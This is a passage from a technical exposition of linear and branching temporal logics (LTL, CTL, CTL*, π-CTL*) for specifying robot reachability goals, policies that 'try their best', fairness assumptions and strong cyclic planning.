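For this robot, the engineer could add a proposition, jammed, and require G ¬jammed, but that covers only this one trap. To cover the original requirement, the engineer would have to find and label every state from which the robot cannot reach D.

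### What an LTL model checker can still test

LTL cannot express EF atD either, but an LTL model checker can test it. The engineer checks G ¬atD, "the robot is never at D". If the check fails, the counterexample is a run that reaches D, so EF atD is true. If G ¬atD holds, D is unreachable.

This works because "the system satisfies G ¬atD" means AG ¬atD, and EF atD is the negation of AG ¬atD. Emerson and Halpern considered it a serious disadvantage of linear time that this negation is not a formula of the logic. The engineer has to infer it from the failed check of G ¬atD.

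The trick does not work for AG EF atD. Its negation, EF AG ¬atD, means that the robot can get into a state from which it can never reach D. Neither formula has the form "all runs satisfy φ", because each combines a claim about all runs with a claim about some run. On the floor plan with the wet epoxy, for example, G ¬kitchen fails at the charger because the robot can drive to the kitchen, but this check does not detect that the robot would be stuck in the epoxy.

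*Which branching-time properties are effectively linear?* (2001) calls a CTL* formula equi-linear if it has the same truth value in any two systems with the same set of label sequences. EF atD is equi-linear because it is true exactly when some sequence includes D. The jammed door example shows that AG EF atD is not equi-linear.

An engineer with only an LTL checker could run the test separately from every reachable state, and expect G ¬atD to fail each time. A CTL model checker gets the same result in one pass by working backwards. To check AG EF kitchen on the floor plan, it does the following:

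1. Mark the kitchen.
2. Mark every state with an arrow into a marked state. This adds the hall, and then the charger.
3. Stop when there is nothing more to mark. The epoxy remains unmarked, since its only arrow leads back to itself.
4. Look for an unmarked state that the robot can reach. The epoxy is one, so AG EF kitchen is false.

The marks act as a new atomic proposition, canReach, and the last step checks the ordinary LTL formula G canReach. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, showed that this idea works for all of CTL*. A program checks the innermost quantified part of the formula with a linear-time algorithm, replaces that part with a new proposition, and repeats until no quantifiers are left. Checking CTL* therefore takes essentially no more computation than checking LTL.

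### A requirement that CTL cannot express

CTL has gaps of its own. Sogokon and colleagues mention that it cannot express FG atD, the requirement that the robot eventually settle at D for good. For a robot that has to end up parked, the requirement is A FG parked. This formula is not in CTL, because G has no quantifier directly in front of it. The obvious repair is AF AG parked, but it means something different, as a robot with two parking bays shows:

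| State | Parked? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| bay 1 | Yes | bay 1, corridor |
| corridor | No | bay 2 |
| bay 2 | Yes | bay 2 |

The robot starts in bay 1 and either stays there forever or drives once through the corridor to bay 2 and stays there. Every run therefore satisfies FG parked, so the system satisfies A FG parked. It does not satisfy the stricter formula AF AG parked, which requires every run to reach a state from which the robot cannot leave its parking place. The run that stays in bay 1 forever never reaches such a state, because the robot could still drive into the corridor at any moment.

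Another candidate, AF EG parked, is too weak. Suppose the corridor leads back to bay 1 instead of to bay 2. The robot starts in a state from which it can stay parked forever, so AF EG parked is true immediately. But the robot can also drive in and out of the bay forever, and that run violates FG parked.

Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to A FG parked. They constructed two series of systems and compared the i-th system in each. In terms of the robot, the first system lets it keep leaving its bay and returning forever. In the second, it can be away from its bay on at most i separate occasions. A FG parked is therefore false of the first and true of the second. They showed by induction on formula length that no CTL formula with i or fewer symbols distinguishes the two. Any proposed CTL translation must therefore be wrong about one of the two systems when i is at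 least the length of the translation.

LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other cannot. CTL* can express both AG EF atD, which LTL cannot, and A FG parked, which CTL cannot, so an engineer can combine them in one specification.

### The debate over linear and branching time

The choice between linear and branching time is older than the use of temporal logic for programs. Vardi, in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), quotes a 1958 letter in which Saul Kripke, then a high-school student, responded to the work of Arthur Prior, the philosopher who founded tense logic. Prior had treated time as a line, but Kripke suggested that if the future is undetermined, the possible next moments and those that could follow each of them form a tree.

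The debate in computer science began with a misunderstanding at a Stanford seminar around 1978. Lamport recalls in a later note on his 1980 paper that Pnueli's new logic confused the participants. In ordinary speech, "it doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops, which is the linear-time meaning. But when computer scientists said that a program doesn't always produce the right answer, they meant that it might produce a wrong one, which is the branching-time meaning.

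Lamport thought branching time suited nondeterministic algorithms, in which a machine explores all the choices and succeeds if any one of them does. He preferred linear time for concurrent programs, because their choices represent different things that might happen, and only one of them will. He also noted that proofs about concurrent programs often assume strong fairness, which means that a process that is infinitely often ready to run must eventually run. Linear-time logic can express this as FG ¬ready ∨ F run, but the branching logic he was considering could not.

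He also rejected a logic that contains both. He argued that people use temporal logic to hide irrelevant details of a model, so a more expressive logic is not automatically better. He left out the operator X because he thought it was too expressive.

Emerson and Halpern answered the point about fairness by showing that it applied only to the weak branching logic Lamport had chosen. CTL* can express every LTL requirement, including strong fairness. They also gave an example in which a specification needs alternatives. Each process in a system serves a terminal, and at any moment a character may or may not arrive from the keyboard. A process should be able to wait forever, because perhaps nobody types anything. It should also be able to receive a character and try to enter the critical section, the part of the program that only one process may execute at a time. Their formula for a waiting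 process is:

EG waiting ∧ EF trying ∧ A(G waiting ∨ F trying)

The natural LTL candidate is the last part alone, G waiting ∨ F trying. A program in which every process eventually tries satisfies this formula, even though the program doesn't allow for a terminal that nobody uses. Emerson and Halpern thought this mattered most when a computer builds the program from the specification, because then only the specification can ensure that both alternatives exist.

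Model checking also seemed faster in branching time. Checking a system of size m against a CTL formula of length n takes time proportional to mn, whereas the standard bound for LTL grows as m·2ⁿ, up to a constant in the exponent. By 2001, CTL was the dominant temporal specification language in industry, but Vardi (2001) argued in *Branching vs. Linear Time* that industry had made the wrong choice. He found CTL unintuitive and hard to use. He also objected that it doesn't support compositional reasoning, in which engineers verify the parts of a system separately, or semi-formal verification, which supplements proof with methods such as simulation. For example, a simulator produces one run at a time, and a run that never visits D is no evidence against AG EF atD.

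Vardi considered LTL too weak and wanted a more expressive logic that remained linear. The makers of the industrial standard PSL chose something similar, after what Vardi describes as a fierce debate between supporters of linear-time and branching-time logic. IBM had proposed a branching-time language and Intel a linear-time one. PSL combines LTL with regular expressions and features for hardware, and adds a branching-time extension to acknowledge IBM's proposal. In 2009 Edmund Clarke, who had introduced CTL model checking with Emerson, wrote in an email, "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic."

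LTL and CTL are both still in use. *Towards realistic large random models of labeled transition systems and their 0-1 laws* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2026) analyses both as popular logics for model checking.

### Is possibility a requirement?

Lamport's main reply to examples such as AG EF atD is that nobody should want them as requirements. In a note on his paper about proving possibility, he considers the claim that a bank's customers should be able to withdraw money from a cash machine. He says possibility is too weak a requirement, because a meteorite could hit the machine and make it possible for anyone to take money, even without an account. Customers actually want the machine to give them the money if they press the right buttons.

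For the robot, the corresponding requirement is that whenever someone sends it to D, it eventually gets there:

G(sent → F atD)

This is an LTL formula, and it avoids a weakness of AG EF atD. The E in AG EF atD requires a run to exist, no matter who or what causes it. If the model includes people who might pick up the robot and carry it, AG EF atD can be true of a robot with a dead motor. It also doesn't guarantee that the robot has a policy, a rule for choosing its actions, that will get it to D.

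If someone can send the robot to D at any time, Lamport's requirement also implies the original one. From any state, an order can arrive at the next step, and every run after that order leads to D, so D is reachable from every state. But G(sent → F atD) also holds in a model where nobody ever sends the robot anywhere, so the engineer still needs to know that an order is always possible in the model.

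Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, accepts proofs of possibility as a sanity check on a specification. Engineers reason about a mathematical model of a keyboard and its user, and if the model makes it impossible to press the q key, the model is wrong. There is no point in proving the same possibility about the real keyboard, where a user can always press q. Lamport came to this view after he learned, to his surprise, that Bob Kurshan regularly used his own model checker to verify possibility properties. Lamport considers the check particularly useful for events that the system cannot prevent. Emerson and Halpern's characters from the keyboard are such events, although Emerson and Halpern wanted to put the possibility into the specification itself.

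One of Lamport's examples, the property that it is always possible for time to advance, matters for any robot model with deadlines. A badly written model can reach a state in which its timing rules conflict and the clock cannot move. Later deadlines then never arrive in the model, so the robot never misses them.

Lamport (2025) keeps this position in the corrected September 2026 version of *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. He writes that knowing a system might do something, without knowing how probable it is, has "almost no practical use", but that possibility can test what he calls the accuracy of a model. He separates two meanings of "always possible". The first is that in every reachable state, the event could happen at the very next step. The second, which he calls "always eventually possible", is that from every reachable state, some sequence of steps leads to the event. AG EF atD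 has the second meaning.

He also recommends a weaker check, because most people, himself included, do too little checking of this kind. The engineer uses a tool to check whether ¬p is true in every reachable state, and makes sure that it is not. For instance, if a model checker confirms that two processes are never in their critical sections together, the engineer should also make sure that a process can enter its critical section at all, because a program that does nothing would pass the first test.

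Lamport's replacement is not always available for robots. If people control the door to D, like the kitchen door in the rescue example, no controller can guarantee G(sent → F atD) without an assumption about the door. D stays reachable, though, because they may open it later. AG EF atD therefore holds for a robot waiting outside the door but not for one that has driven onto wet epoxy and got stuck. If the door stays shut after the order, both robots violate G(sent → F atD), so that formula doesn't distinguish them.

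### Proving possibility in a linear-time logic

Lamport shows how to prove that an event is always eventually possible without leaving linear time. The method uses a fairness condition, which requires the robot not to pass up certain opportunities forever. To prove AG EF atD, the engineer looks for a condition, Fair, with two features:

1. Every run of the system that satisfies Fair also satisfies GF atD.
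2. Every finite beginning of a run has a continuation that satisfies Fair.

Lamport calls the second feature machine closure. Together, the two features imply that D is reachable from every state the robot can reach. For any such state, some finite beginning of a run ends there. By the second feature, this beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies Fair. By the first, that run visits D infinitely often, so it visits D at some point after the chosen state.

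In the open-door system, the robot can enter D whenever it is in the corridor. A suitable condition is that if it has this opportunity infinitely often, it takes it infinitely often:

GF corridor → GF(corridor ∧ X atD)

The robot always returns from D to the corridor, so every run visits the corridor infinitely often. Any run that satisfies the condition therefore visits D infinitely often, so the first feature holds. The second holds because after any finite beginning the robot can start going back and forth between the corridor and D. Hence AG EF atD is true.

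The real robot does not have to satisfy the fairness condition. It may stay in the corridor forever, and AG EF atD still holds. The condition serves only to pick out runs that show D is reachable.

The second feature prevents false proofs. If an engineer copies the formula to the locked-door system, no run satisfies it, because the robot is always in the corridor and never enters D. The first feature then holds trivially, since there are no runs to check, but the second fails, so the proof fails too. According to Lamport's book, the second feature always holds if Fair consists of strong fairness conditions on steps that the system can actually take, so it doesn't need to be checked each time. Each of these conditions requires that a step happen infinitely often if it is possible infinitely often.

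The method also gives the right answer on the floor plan. Without the epoxy, strong fairness for the steps from the charger to the hall and from the hall to the kitchen is enough to prove AG EF kitchen. With the epoxy, the robot may go from the charger to the hall and then get stuck on the epoxy. This run never visits the kitchen, yet it satisfies both fairness conditions because each step was possible only finitely often, so the proof fails. The engineer cannot fix it by adding G ¬epoxy to Fair, because a run that begins charger, hall, epoxy has no continuation that satisfies G ¬epoxy, and the second feature would fail.

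Lamport also proved that the method is complete, provided that the engineer can prove the necessary facts about individual steps. If p is always eventually possible, a suitable condition exists. His proof gives a general way to find one. Each state is assigned the fewest steps that lead from it to p. The condition then requires that, from some moment on, the system take only steps that reduce this number, and that it not stop before reaching p.

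Lamport's own worked example has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by one or, if x is 0, may change y by one instead. The numbers could represent a robot's location in an endless warehouse, where y is the aisle number, x is the position along the aisle, and the robot can change aisles only at position 0. To prove that the robot can always reach aisle 17, Lamport uses a condition that requires it, from some point on, to move only towards position 0 and, once there, only towards aisle 17. The proof covers all of the warehouse's infinitely many states, which a model checker could not examine one by one.

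These proofs are consistent with the fact that no LTL formula expresses AG EF atD. That result rules out a single formula that is correct for every system, whereas Lamport's conditions refer to the steps of one system, and another system may need different ones. For a model with finitely many states, an engineer doesn't need to find such a condition. Lamport notes that a linear-time specification of a finite-state system should yield the same transition system as a branching-time one, so the same checking algorithm works for both.

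## An agent that must do its best when success is not guaranteed

AG EF atD can hold for a robot that never tries to reach D. An engineer may want the robot to do its best to get there, even though its actions can go wrong and no plan is certain to work. Baral and Zhao (2004), in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, examined this goal with a small abstract example and extended CTL* to express it.

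### Five states and seven policies

The agent starts in state s1 and should reach a state where p is true. The only such state is s4.

| State | Actions and their possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| s1 | a1 leads to s2 or s3; a6 leads to s5 |
| s2 | a2 leads to s4; a5 leads to s4 or s5; a7 leads to s4 or leaves the agent in s2 |
| s3 | a3 leads to s4 or s5; a4 leads to s5 |
| s4 (p is true) | none |
| s5 | none |

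The agent can also wait in any state, which leaves it where it is. Waiting is its only action in s5, so s5 is a dead end. When an action has two possible outcomes, the agent does not choose which one occurs.

A fixed list of actions is not enough here, because the agent cannot know in advance whether a1 will take it to s2 or s3. It needs a policy that gives an action for each state. Baral and Zhao compare seven:

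| Policy | In s1 | In s2 | In s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| π2 | a1 | a5 | a3 |
| π3 | a6 | waits | waits |
| π4 | a1 | a2 | a4 |
| π5 | a1 | a5 | a4 |
| π6 | a1 | a7 | a3 |
| π7 | a1 | a7 | a4 |

The best policy is π1. In s2 it takes the only action that is certain to work, and in s3 it takes the only action that has any chance. The worst is π3, which goes straight to the dead end. Between them, π6 is better than π2 because a failed a7 leaves the agent in s2 with another chance, while a failed a5 leaves it in s5.

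### Why EF p and AF p don't work

The formula EF p is true in s1 because the agent could go to s2 and then to s4. It is true whichever policy the agent follows, so even π3 satisfies it.

AF p is too strong. It is false in s1. It is also false in s2, even though a2 is certain to work there, because the agent could take a5 instead and end up in s5. Since the agent can wait forever in any state, AF p is false everywhere except s4.

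The path quantifiers A and E range over every path the world allows, including paths the agent would take only under some other policy. The policy therefore doesn't affect whether EF p or AF p is true in s1, so we can't use either formula to accept π1 and reject π3.

Requiring every run of a policy to satisfy the LTL formula F p doesn't help either, because each of the seven policies has a run that ends in s5. Pistore and Traverso (2001) pointed out in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains* that a plan whose actions have uncertain outcomes can enforce some requirements on all its executions and others only on some.

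### Quantifiers for the policy's own paths

Baral and Zhao's logic, π-CTL*, keeps A and E and adds two quantifiers for the policy π that the agent is following:

- Aπ φ is true in a state if φ holds on every path from that state that π allows.
- Eπ φ is true in a state if φ holds on at least one path from that state that π allows.

The logic uses two sets of arrows between states. The world has an arrow from s to t if some action can lead from s to t, and the policy π has one if the action it chooses in s can lead to t. A and E follow the world's arrows, and Aπ and Eπ follow the policy's.

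The logic can express several versions of the goal of reaching p. The last column shows what happens if the agent starts in s2 instead, where only its choice of action in that state matters.

| Goal | Formula | Policies that meet it from s1 | Actions that meet it from s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is possible | Eπ F p | all except π3 | a2, a5, a7 |
| Success is guaranteed | Aπ F p | none | a2 |
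| Success stays possible throughout | Aπ G Eπ F p | none | a2, a7 |
| Wherever p is reachable, the policy keeps it reachable | Aπ G(EF p → Eπ F p) | π1, π2, π6 | a2, a5, a7 |

No policy can guarantee success from s1, or even ensure that success always remains possible. The agent must take a1 to have any chance of succeeding, but a1 may lead to s3, where both a3 and a4 can lead to the dead end.

Planning researchers call policies that meet the first three goals weak, strong and strong cyclic, respectively. Under the definitions in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025), an agent with a weak policy may eventually succeed but may also reach a dead end. A single failed run doesn't refute "may eventually succeed", because that is a property of the policy. If π1 takes the agent to s5, Eπ F p was still true when the agent set out.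 An agent with a strong cyclic policy always succeeds, assuming fairness, which rules out failing forever at something that keeps being possible.

The formula in the last row comes closest to "do your best". It compares whether p is reachable at all, EF p, with whether it is reachable under the policy, Eπ F p. In s3 the agent can still reach p by taking a3, so π4, which takes a4 there, violates the formula. In s5 the agent can no longer reach p, so the formula requires nothing more, and π1 satisfies it even though it may fail to reach p.

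Mixing the two kinds of quantifier also gives Aπ G EF p, which requires the agent to stay in states from which p is reachable but doesn't require it to reach p. *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (Zhao, 2010) describes such an agent as navigating among states that have a chance of reaching p. All seven policies violate this formula from s1 because each can lead to s5. A policy of waiting in s1 forever satisfies it.

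If success must "stay possible throughout", it must stay possible even after the agent has succeeded. Aπ G Eπ F atD is therefore false on the one-way trip through D to the storeroom. An engineer who needs only one visit can write Aπ(G Eπ F atD ∨ (Eπ F atD U atD)), which drops the requirement once the robot has reached D.

### Trying for the goal, then settling for rescue

An agent that can no longer reach p may have a second goal, q. Baral and Zhao give two versions of "try p, and if it becomes impossible, turn to q". In the stricter one, the agent must be certain to reach q:

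Aπ G((EF p → Eπ F p) ∧ (¬EF p → Aπ F q))

In the milder one, it only has to try for q while q is still reachable:

Aπ G((EF p → Eπ F p) ∧ ((¬EF p ∧ EF q) → Eπ F q))

Suppose q means that someone has rescued the agent. We can add a sixth state, s6, where q is true, and let the agent call for help in s5, which always takes it to s6. All seven policies now include the call. The formula Aπ F(p ∨ q), which is the LTL requirement "reach the goal or be rescued" applied to the policy's runs, gives poor results:

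| Requirement | Policies that meet it from s1 |
|---|---|
| Aπ F(p ∨ q) | π1, π2, π3, π4, π5 |
| "Try p, then secure q", strict version | π1, π2, π6 |

The LTL requirement accepts π3, which drives straight to the dead end and calls for help. It rejects π6, because a7 might fail forever and leave the agent in s2, neither successful nor rescued. Baral and Zhao's formula rejects π3, because p was reachable when the agent gave up on it. The formula therefore rules out getting stuck on purpose to be rescued, and it does so without needing a separate proposition for accidents.

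If the call may go unanswered, every policy from s1 might end in s5, so none meets the strict version there. π1, π2 and π6 still meet the milder version.

The result also depends on what happens after the rescue. If the rescuers carry the agent from s6 back to s1, p is reachable from s5 again, so the agent never has to turn to q. The policies π4, π5 and π7 then pass too. Under these policies the agent gives up in s3, but after a rescue it has another chance to reach s2 and then p. Only π3 still fails. Like the LTL formulas for rescue, neither version limits the number of rescues.

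Another difficulty is that Baral and Zhao let the world's arrows include steps that other people cause, while the policy's arrows include only the agent's own actions. If p is reachable from s5 only because a passer-by might carry the agent to s4, then EF p is true in s5 but Eπ F p is false. Every policy that can end in s5, including π1, then violates the formula. As future work, they suggested separate quantifiers for the agent's steps and other people's.

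### Whether CTL* can express these goals

Baral and Zhao introduced π-CTL* to express goals that they argued CTL* cannot. For three of the four goals in the table above, whether CTL* can express them depends on which graph the engineer checks. If the engineer gives a model checker only the policy's arrows, A and E mean the same as Aπ and Eπ. "Success is possible" is then EF p, "success is guaranteed" is AF p, and "success stays possible throughout" is AG EF p, the formula for a robot that must always be able to reach a given room.

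Baral and Zhao knew of this option but added new quantifiers because some goals need both kinds, such as "wherever p is reachable, the policy keeps it reachable". No CTL* formula on the policy's graph expresses this goal. Suppose the agent's policy is to wait forever in its starting state, where p is false. In one world, another action would take it to a state where p is true, and in a second world no action would. In both worlds the policy's graph is a single state with an arrow back to itself, but the agent violates the goal only in the first. A CTL* formula on the world's graph cannot express it either, because π1 and π3 act in the same world and only π1 meets the goal.

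What CTL* lacks, then, is a way to compare the policy's paths with the world's in one formula. An engineer can get around this with two checks:

1. On the world's graph, find the states where EF p is true and label them canReach.
2. On the policy's graph, check AG(canReach → EF p).

Zhao checks any π-CTL* formula in the same way, by labelling states on both graphs. He shows that checking a given policy is PSPACE-complete, as is checking a CTL* formula. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is harder. It is EXPTIME-hard when the world is described compactly, by the preconditions and effects of its actions.

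A single CTL* formula can even express the comparison if the model also records which steps follow the policy. Suppose the model has two copies of each state, one reached by steps the policy allows and the other by any step the world allows, and onPolicy is true only in the first copy. Then Eπ φ becomes E(XG onPolicy ∧ φ), which means that φ holds on some path whose every step follows the policy. So the limitation lies partly in the ordinary model, which doesn't record what the agent has chosen.

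Zhao's proof about CTL* turns on the same missing information. He compares two worlds with the same arrows, from s1 to s2, where p is true, and from s1 to s3, where it is false:

| World | Actions in s1 | Can the agent make sure of p? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | one action leads to s2, another leads to s3 | Yes |
| Chance | a single action leads to s2 or s3 | No |

Every CTL* formula has the same truth value in s1 in both worlds, because the arrows don't show which outcomes belong to the same action. CTL* on the world's graph therefore cannot express that the agent can guarantee p.

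In *A logic-based agent that plans for extended reachability goals*, Pereira and de Barros (2008) found CTL inadequate for planning for much the same reason. Their alternative, α-CTL, builds actions into its operators. For example, a formula that starts with the universal "next" operator is true in a state if some action there has only outcomes that satisfy the rest of the formula. In α-CTL, the formula for guaranteed success is true in s1 of the choice world and false in s1 of the chance world.

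Dos Santos and colleagues built a planner on α-CTL. It takes a goal and the kind of policy wanted, then works backwards from the goal states. For a strong policy, it adds an action only if every outcome is a state it has already accepted. For a weak policy, one such outcome is enough. They tested the planner on strong cyclic policies in four standard planning domains. It solved every task, as did the leading planner PR2, which was somewhat faster overall. An older planner, PRP, solved only two thirds of the tasks in one domain. The α-CTL planner did better when the goal also described the dead ends to avoid, because it could then skip the search stage that finds them. PRP and PR2 cannot handle goals of that form.

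### TryReach and DoReach

*Planning with a Language for Extended Goals* (Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso, 2002) had already addressed instructions such as "try to reach p". It introduced a new goal language instead of extending a temporal logic. The basic goals include DoReach p and TryReach p for reaching p, and DoMaint p and TryMaint p for keeping p true. Connectives such as Then, Fail and Repeat combine these goals. For example, "g Fail h" tells the agent to pursue g and switch to h if g proves unachievable. The language defines which finite paths count as failures for each goal, and a policy satisfies the goal if it allows none of them.

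Baral and Zhao translated the basic goals into π-CTL*:

| Goal | Translation |
|---|---|
| DoReach p | Aπ F p |
| TryReach p | Aπ G Eπ F p |
| DoMaint p | Aπ G p |
| TryMaint p | Aπ G p |

TryReach is stricter than the English word "try". No policy satisfies TryReach p from s1, not even π1, because no policy can rule out the dead end. Someone who says "try to reach p" would normally accept π1. The weaker formula Aπ G(EF p → Eπ F p) is closer to that meaning, since it requires nothing more of an agent that can no longer succeed.

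Baral and Zhao objected that TryMaint p and DoMaint p mean the same thing in the language when they stand alone. They proposed Aπ G Eπ G p as a more intuitive reading of TryMaint, meaning that in every state the agent reaches, the policy allows some path on which p always holds. But this is equivalent to Aπ G p, because a path on which p always holds includes its first state, so p must hold in every state the agent reaches. Their other suggestion, Eπ G p, requires only that p always hold on at least one path from the starting state. An engineer who wants the agent to keep trying could write Aπ G(EG p → Eπ G p), by analogy with the formula for reaching p.

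Their stronger argument for π-CTL* is that its operators combine freely. "Reach p and keep it true from then on" is Aπ FG p, and they could not see how to state this in the goal language, which restricts how goals can be nested. They also found several reasonable meanings for "try p, and if that fails, q", and Fail can express only one of them. They nevertheless credited Dal Lago and colleagues as the first, to their knowledge, to raise these problems.

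### Choosing the best available policy

π2 satisfies the goal "wherever p is reachable, the policy keeps it reachable", even though it takes the risky action a5 in s2, where a2 is certain to work. A formula that rules out π2 for this reason has to express that another policy would have guaranteed success.

Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, proved that π-CTL* cannot in general express the requirement that an agent do its best to reach a goal. They used two worlds, each with a start state where p is false and a goal state where p is true. In both worlds the agent has an unreliable action that either takes it to the goal or leaves it at the start. In the second world it also has a reliable action that always takes it to the goal. Always choosing the unreliable action is the best the agent can do in the first world, but not in the second.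 The reliable action adds no new transition, because the unreliable one can already lead to the goal. The world's transitions and the policy's transitions are therefore the same in both cases, so every π-CTL* formula gives the same answer.

Their solution was to quantify over policies. The formula ∃π φ is true in a state if some policy would make φ true there, and any Aπ or Eπ inside φ refers to that policy instead of the agent's own. Thus ∃π Aπ F p means that some policy guarantees p from the current state. This formula can't serve as a goal by itself, because it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. It is useful as a condition:

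Aπ G(∃π Aπ F p → Aπ F p)

This means that whenever the agent is in a state where some policy guarantees success, its own policy must guarantee success too. Baral, Lifschitz and Zhao (2005), in the slides *Formulating "Trying Ones Best"*, applied conditions of this kind to the seven policies:

| In every state the agent reaches | Formula inside Aπ G | Policies that meet it from s1 |
|---|---|---|
| if success can be possible, it is possible | ∃π Eπ F p → Eπ F p | π1, π2, π6 |
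| if success can stay possible throughout, it does | ∃π Aπ G Eπ F p → Aπ G Eπ F p | π1, π3, π4, π6, π7 |
| if success can be guaranteed, it is guaranteed | ∃π Aπ F p → Aπ F p | π1, π3, π4 |
| all three | the three formulas joined by ∧ | π1 |

The surrendering policy π3 meets two of the conditions because it never reaches s2, the only state without p where success can be guaranteed or kept possible throughout. It fails the condition about possible success. Only π1 meets all three, so their conjunction is one way to define "trying one's best".

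In this example, the conditions about possible and guaranteed success are enough to single out π1. The condition about keeping success possible would matter if a2 were unavailable. No policy could then guarantee p from s2, and the other two conditions would accept both π2 and π6. This condition would reject π2, because π2 risks the dead end when it could keep trying a7 instead.

If every transition in the model comes from the agent's own actions, the condition that success is possible doesn't need a quantifier over policies. If any path leads to p, a shortest such path never visits a state twice, so a policy can follow it by choosing one action for each state. This makes ∃π Eπ F p equivalent to EF p. The two can differ when the model also includes other people's steps. For example, if only a passer-by could free the agent from s5, EF p is true there but ∃π Eπ F p is false. The agent therefore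 doesn't violate the new formula by missing an escape that was never under its control.

These conditions don't rank every pair of policies. The slides place π4 and π6 below π1 but don't say which of the two is better. In s2, π4 guarantees success while π6 may keep trying forever, but in s3 only π6 has a chance of success. The conditions also don't account for probability. If s3 had two actions that could each lead to s4 or s5, one usually succeeding and the other usually failing, the formula for trying one's best would accept either.

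Quantifying over policies can also express a stronger requirement than AG EF atD, that the robot always have a policy guaranteed to reach some place. Zhao gives the example of a robot travelling to a destination q that should be able, all along the way, to switch to a policy guaranteed to reach a charging station, p:

Aπ((∃π Aπ F p) U q)

The robot never has to visit the charging station, but until it reaches q, it must stay in states from which it could guarantee reaching the station.

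An agent's best depends on which policies it can follow. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent has to visit p and then q, and the only route to q leads back through the starting state. A policy that assigns one action to each state must do the same thing on both visits to the start, so it can't head for p the first time and q the second. An agent that remembers where it has been can. If the agent is required to complete the task whenever some policy available to it guarantees success, an agent with memory has to make both visits, while an agent without memory has no such policy and meets the requirement even by doing nothing.

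## A robot that retries until it succeeds

A robot in a hall has to drive through a narrow doorway into a room. If an attempt fails, it stays in the hall and tries again. AF room, which requires every run of this policy to reach the room, is false because on one run every attempt fails. EF room, which requires only that some run reach the room, is true, but it is also true of a robot that gets through once in a million attempts and otherwise falls down a flight of stairs.

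Most people would accept the first robot and reject the second. An engineer can justify this distinction by assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed, or by calculating the probabilities.

### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes the three grades of plan that Baral and Zhao expressed with their policy quantifiers. A weak plan can succeed, a strong plan is guaranteed to succeed, and a strong cyclic plan works by trial and error, so that success always remains possible.

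| Doorway | Possible results of an attempt | Weak | Strong | Strong cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow | room, hall | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrow, with a sill that can break a wheel | room, hall, broken | Yes | No | No |

The earliest definition of a strong cyclic plan amounted to AG EF room, according to *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018). Later definitions don't cover what happens after the robot reaches the goal.

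Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, describe the grades of plan as a game between a hostile player and a friendly one, who take turns choosing how the robot's actions turn out. A strong plan succeeds even if the hostile player chooses every outcome, while a weak plan succeeds if the friendly player chooses them all. A strong cyclic plan succeeds even if the hostile player chooses any finite number of outcomes first, as long as the friendly player then chooses the rest.

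If the goal is only to reach a place, extra turns make no difference, because the friendly player can finish the task in one turn. Such goals therefore have exactly three grades. Pistore and Vardi found eight grades for LTL goals in general.

### Assuming that bad luck ends

For the narrow doorway, the fairness assumption is an LTL formula:

GF attempt → GF(attempt ∧ X room)

The engineer assumes that if the robot attempts the doorway infinitely often, it gets through infinitely often. The run on which every attempt fails violates this assumption, so the engineer can ignore that run. The robot reaches the room on all the other runs.

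A larger model needs one such fairness formula for each possible outcome of each action in each state. A strong cyclic plan always keeps the goal reachable. If the plan has finitely many states and one action per state, fairness guarantees that the robot eventually reaches the goal.

1. Since there are finitely many states, the run visits some state s infinitely often.
2. The plan is strong cyclic, so some path leads from s through s₁, s₂ and so on to the goal.
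3. The robot takes the same action every time it is in s, and s₁ is a possible outcome. By fairness, the run visits s₁ infinitely often.
4. The same reasoning applies to s₂ and to every later state on the path. The run therefore reaches the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

D'Ippolito and colleagues proved that the converse also holds, so strong cyclic plans are exactly the plans that succeed in every fair environment. Fairness doesn't guarantee success for the robot that can break a wheel. If the wheel breaks on the first attempt, the run is still fair because the robot never tries again.

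Lamport used fairness conditions to prove that an event stays possible, without assuming that the real system satisfies them, but here the engineer does make that assumption. If someone has locked the door, the assumption is false and the robot may keep trying forever.

Fairness in this form also doesn't guarantee that every possible finite sequence of outcomes occurs. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) gives an example that we can picture as a robot in a corridor. From the middle, the robot goes to the left end or the right end, and from either end it returns to the middle. Suppose it always alternates between the two ends. Both outcomes occur infinitely often, so the run is fair. But the robot never visits the left end twice in a row, so F(left ∧ XX left) is false.

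If chance decided each turn, two lefts in a row would eventually occur with probability 1. Aminof and colleagues found three published papers whose planning algorithms treated the two assumptions as interchangeable. The assumptions are interchangeable for goals of the form F room, but not for LTL goals in general.

### Success with probability 1

A Markov chain is a transition system with a probability on each arrow, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. Once the robot's policy is fixed and the odds of each outcome are known, the robot and its surroundings form a Markov chain. The following theorem then does the work of the fairness assumption:

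**If a Markov chain has finitely many states, and the robot can still get to the goal from every state it can reach, then it reaches the goal with probability 1.**

To see why, let n be the number of states. From each state, some path of at most n steps leads to the goal. Let q be the smallest probability among these paths, which is above zero because there are finitely many. In any n steps, the robot misses the goal with probability at most 1 − q. It misses the goal for k such stretches in a row with probability at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

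If each attempt at the narrow doorway succeeds with probability 0.80 and otherwise changes nothing, the probability that the robot is still in the hall after three attempts is 0.2³, or 0.008. AF room is still false because there is a run on which every attempt fails, but that run has probability 0.

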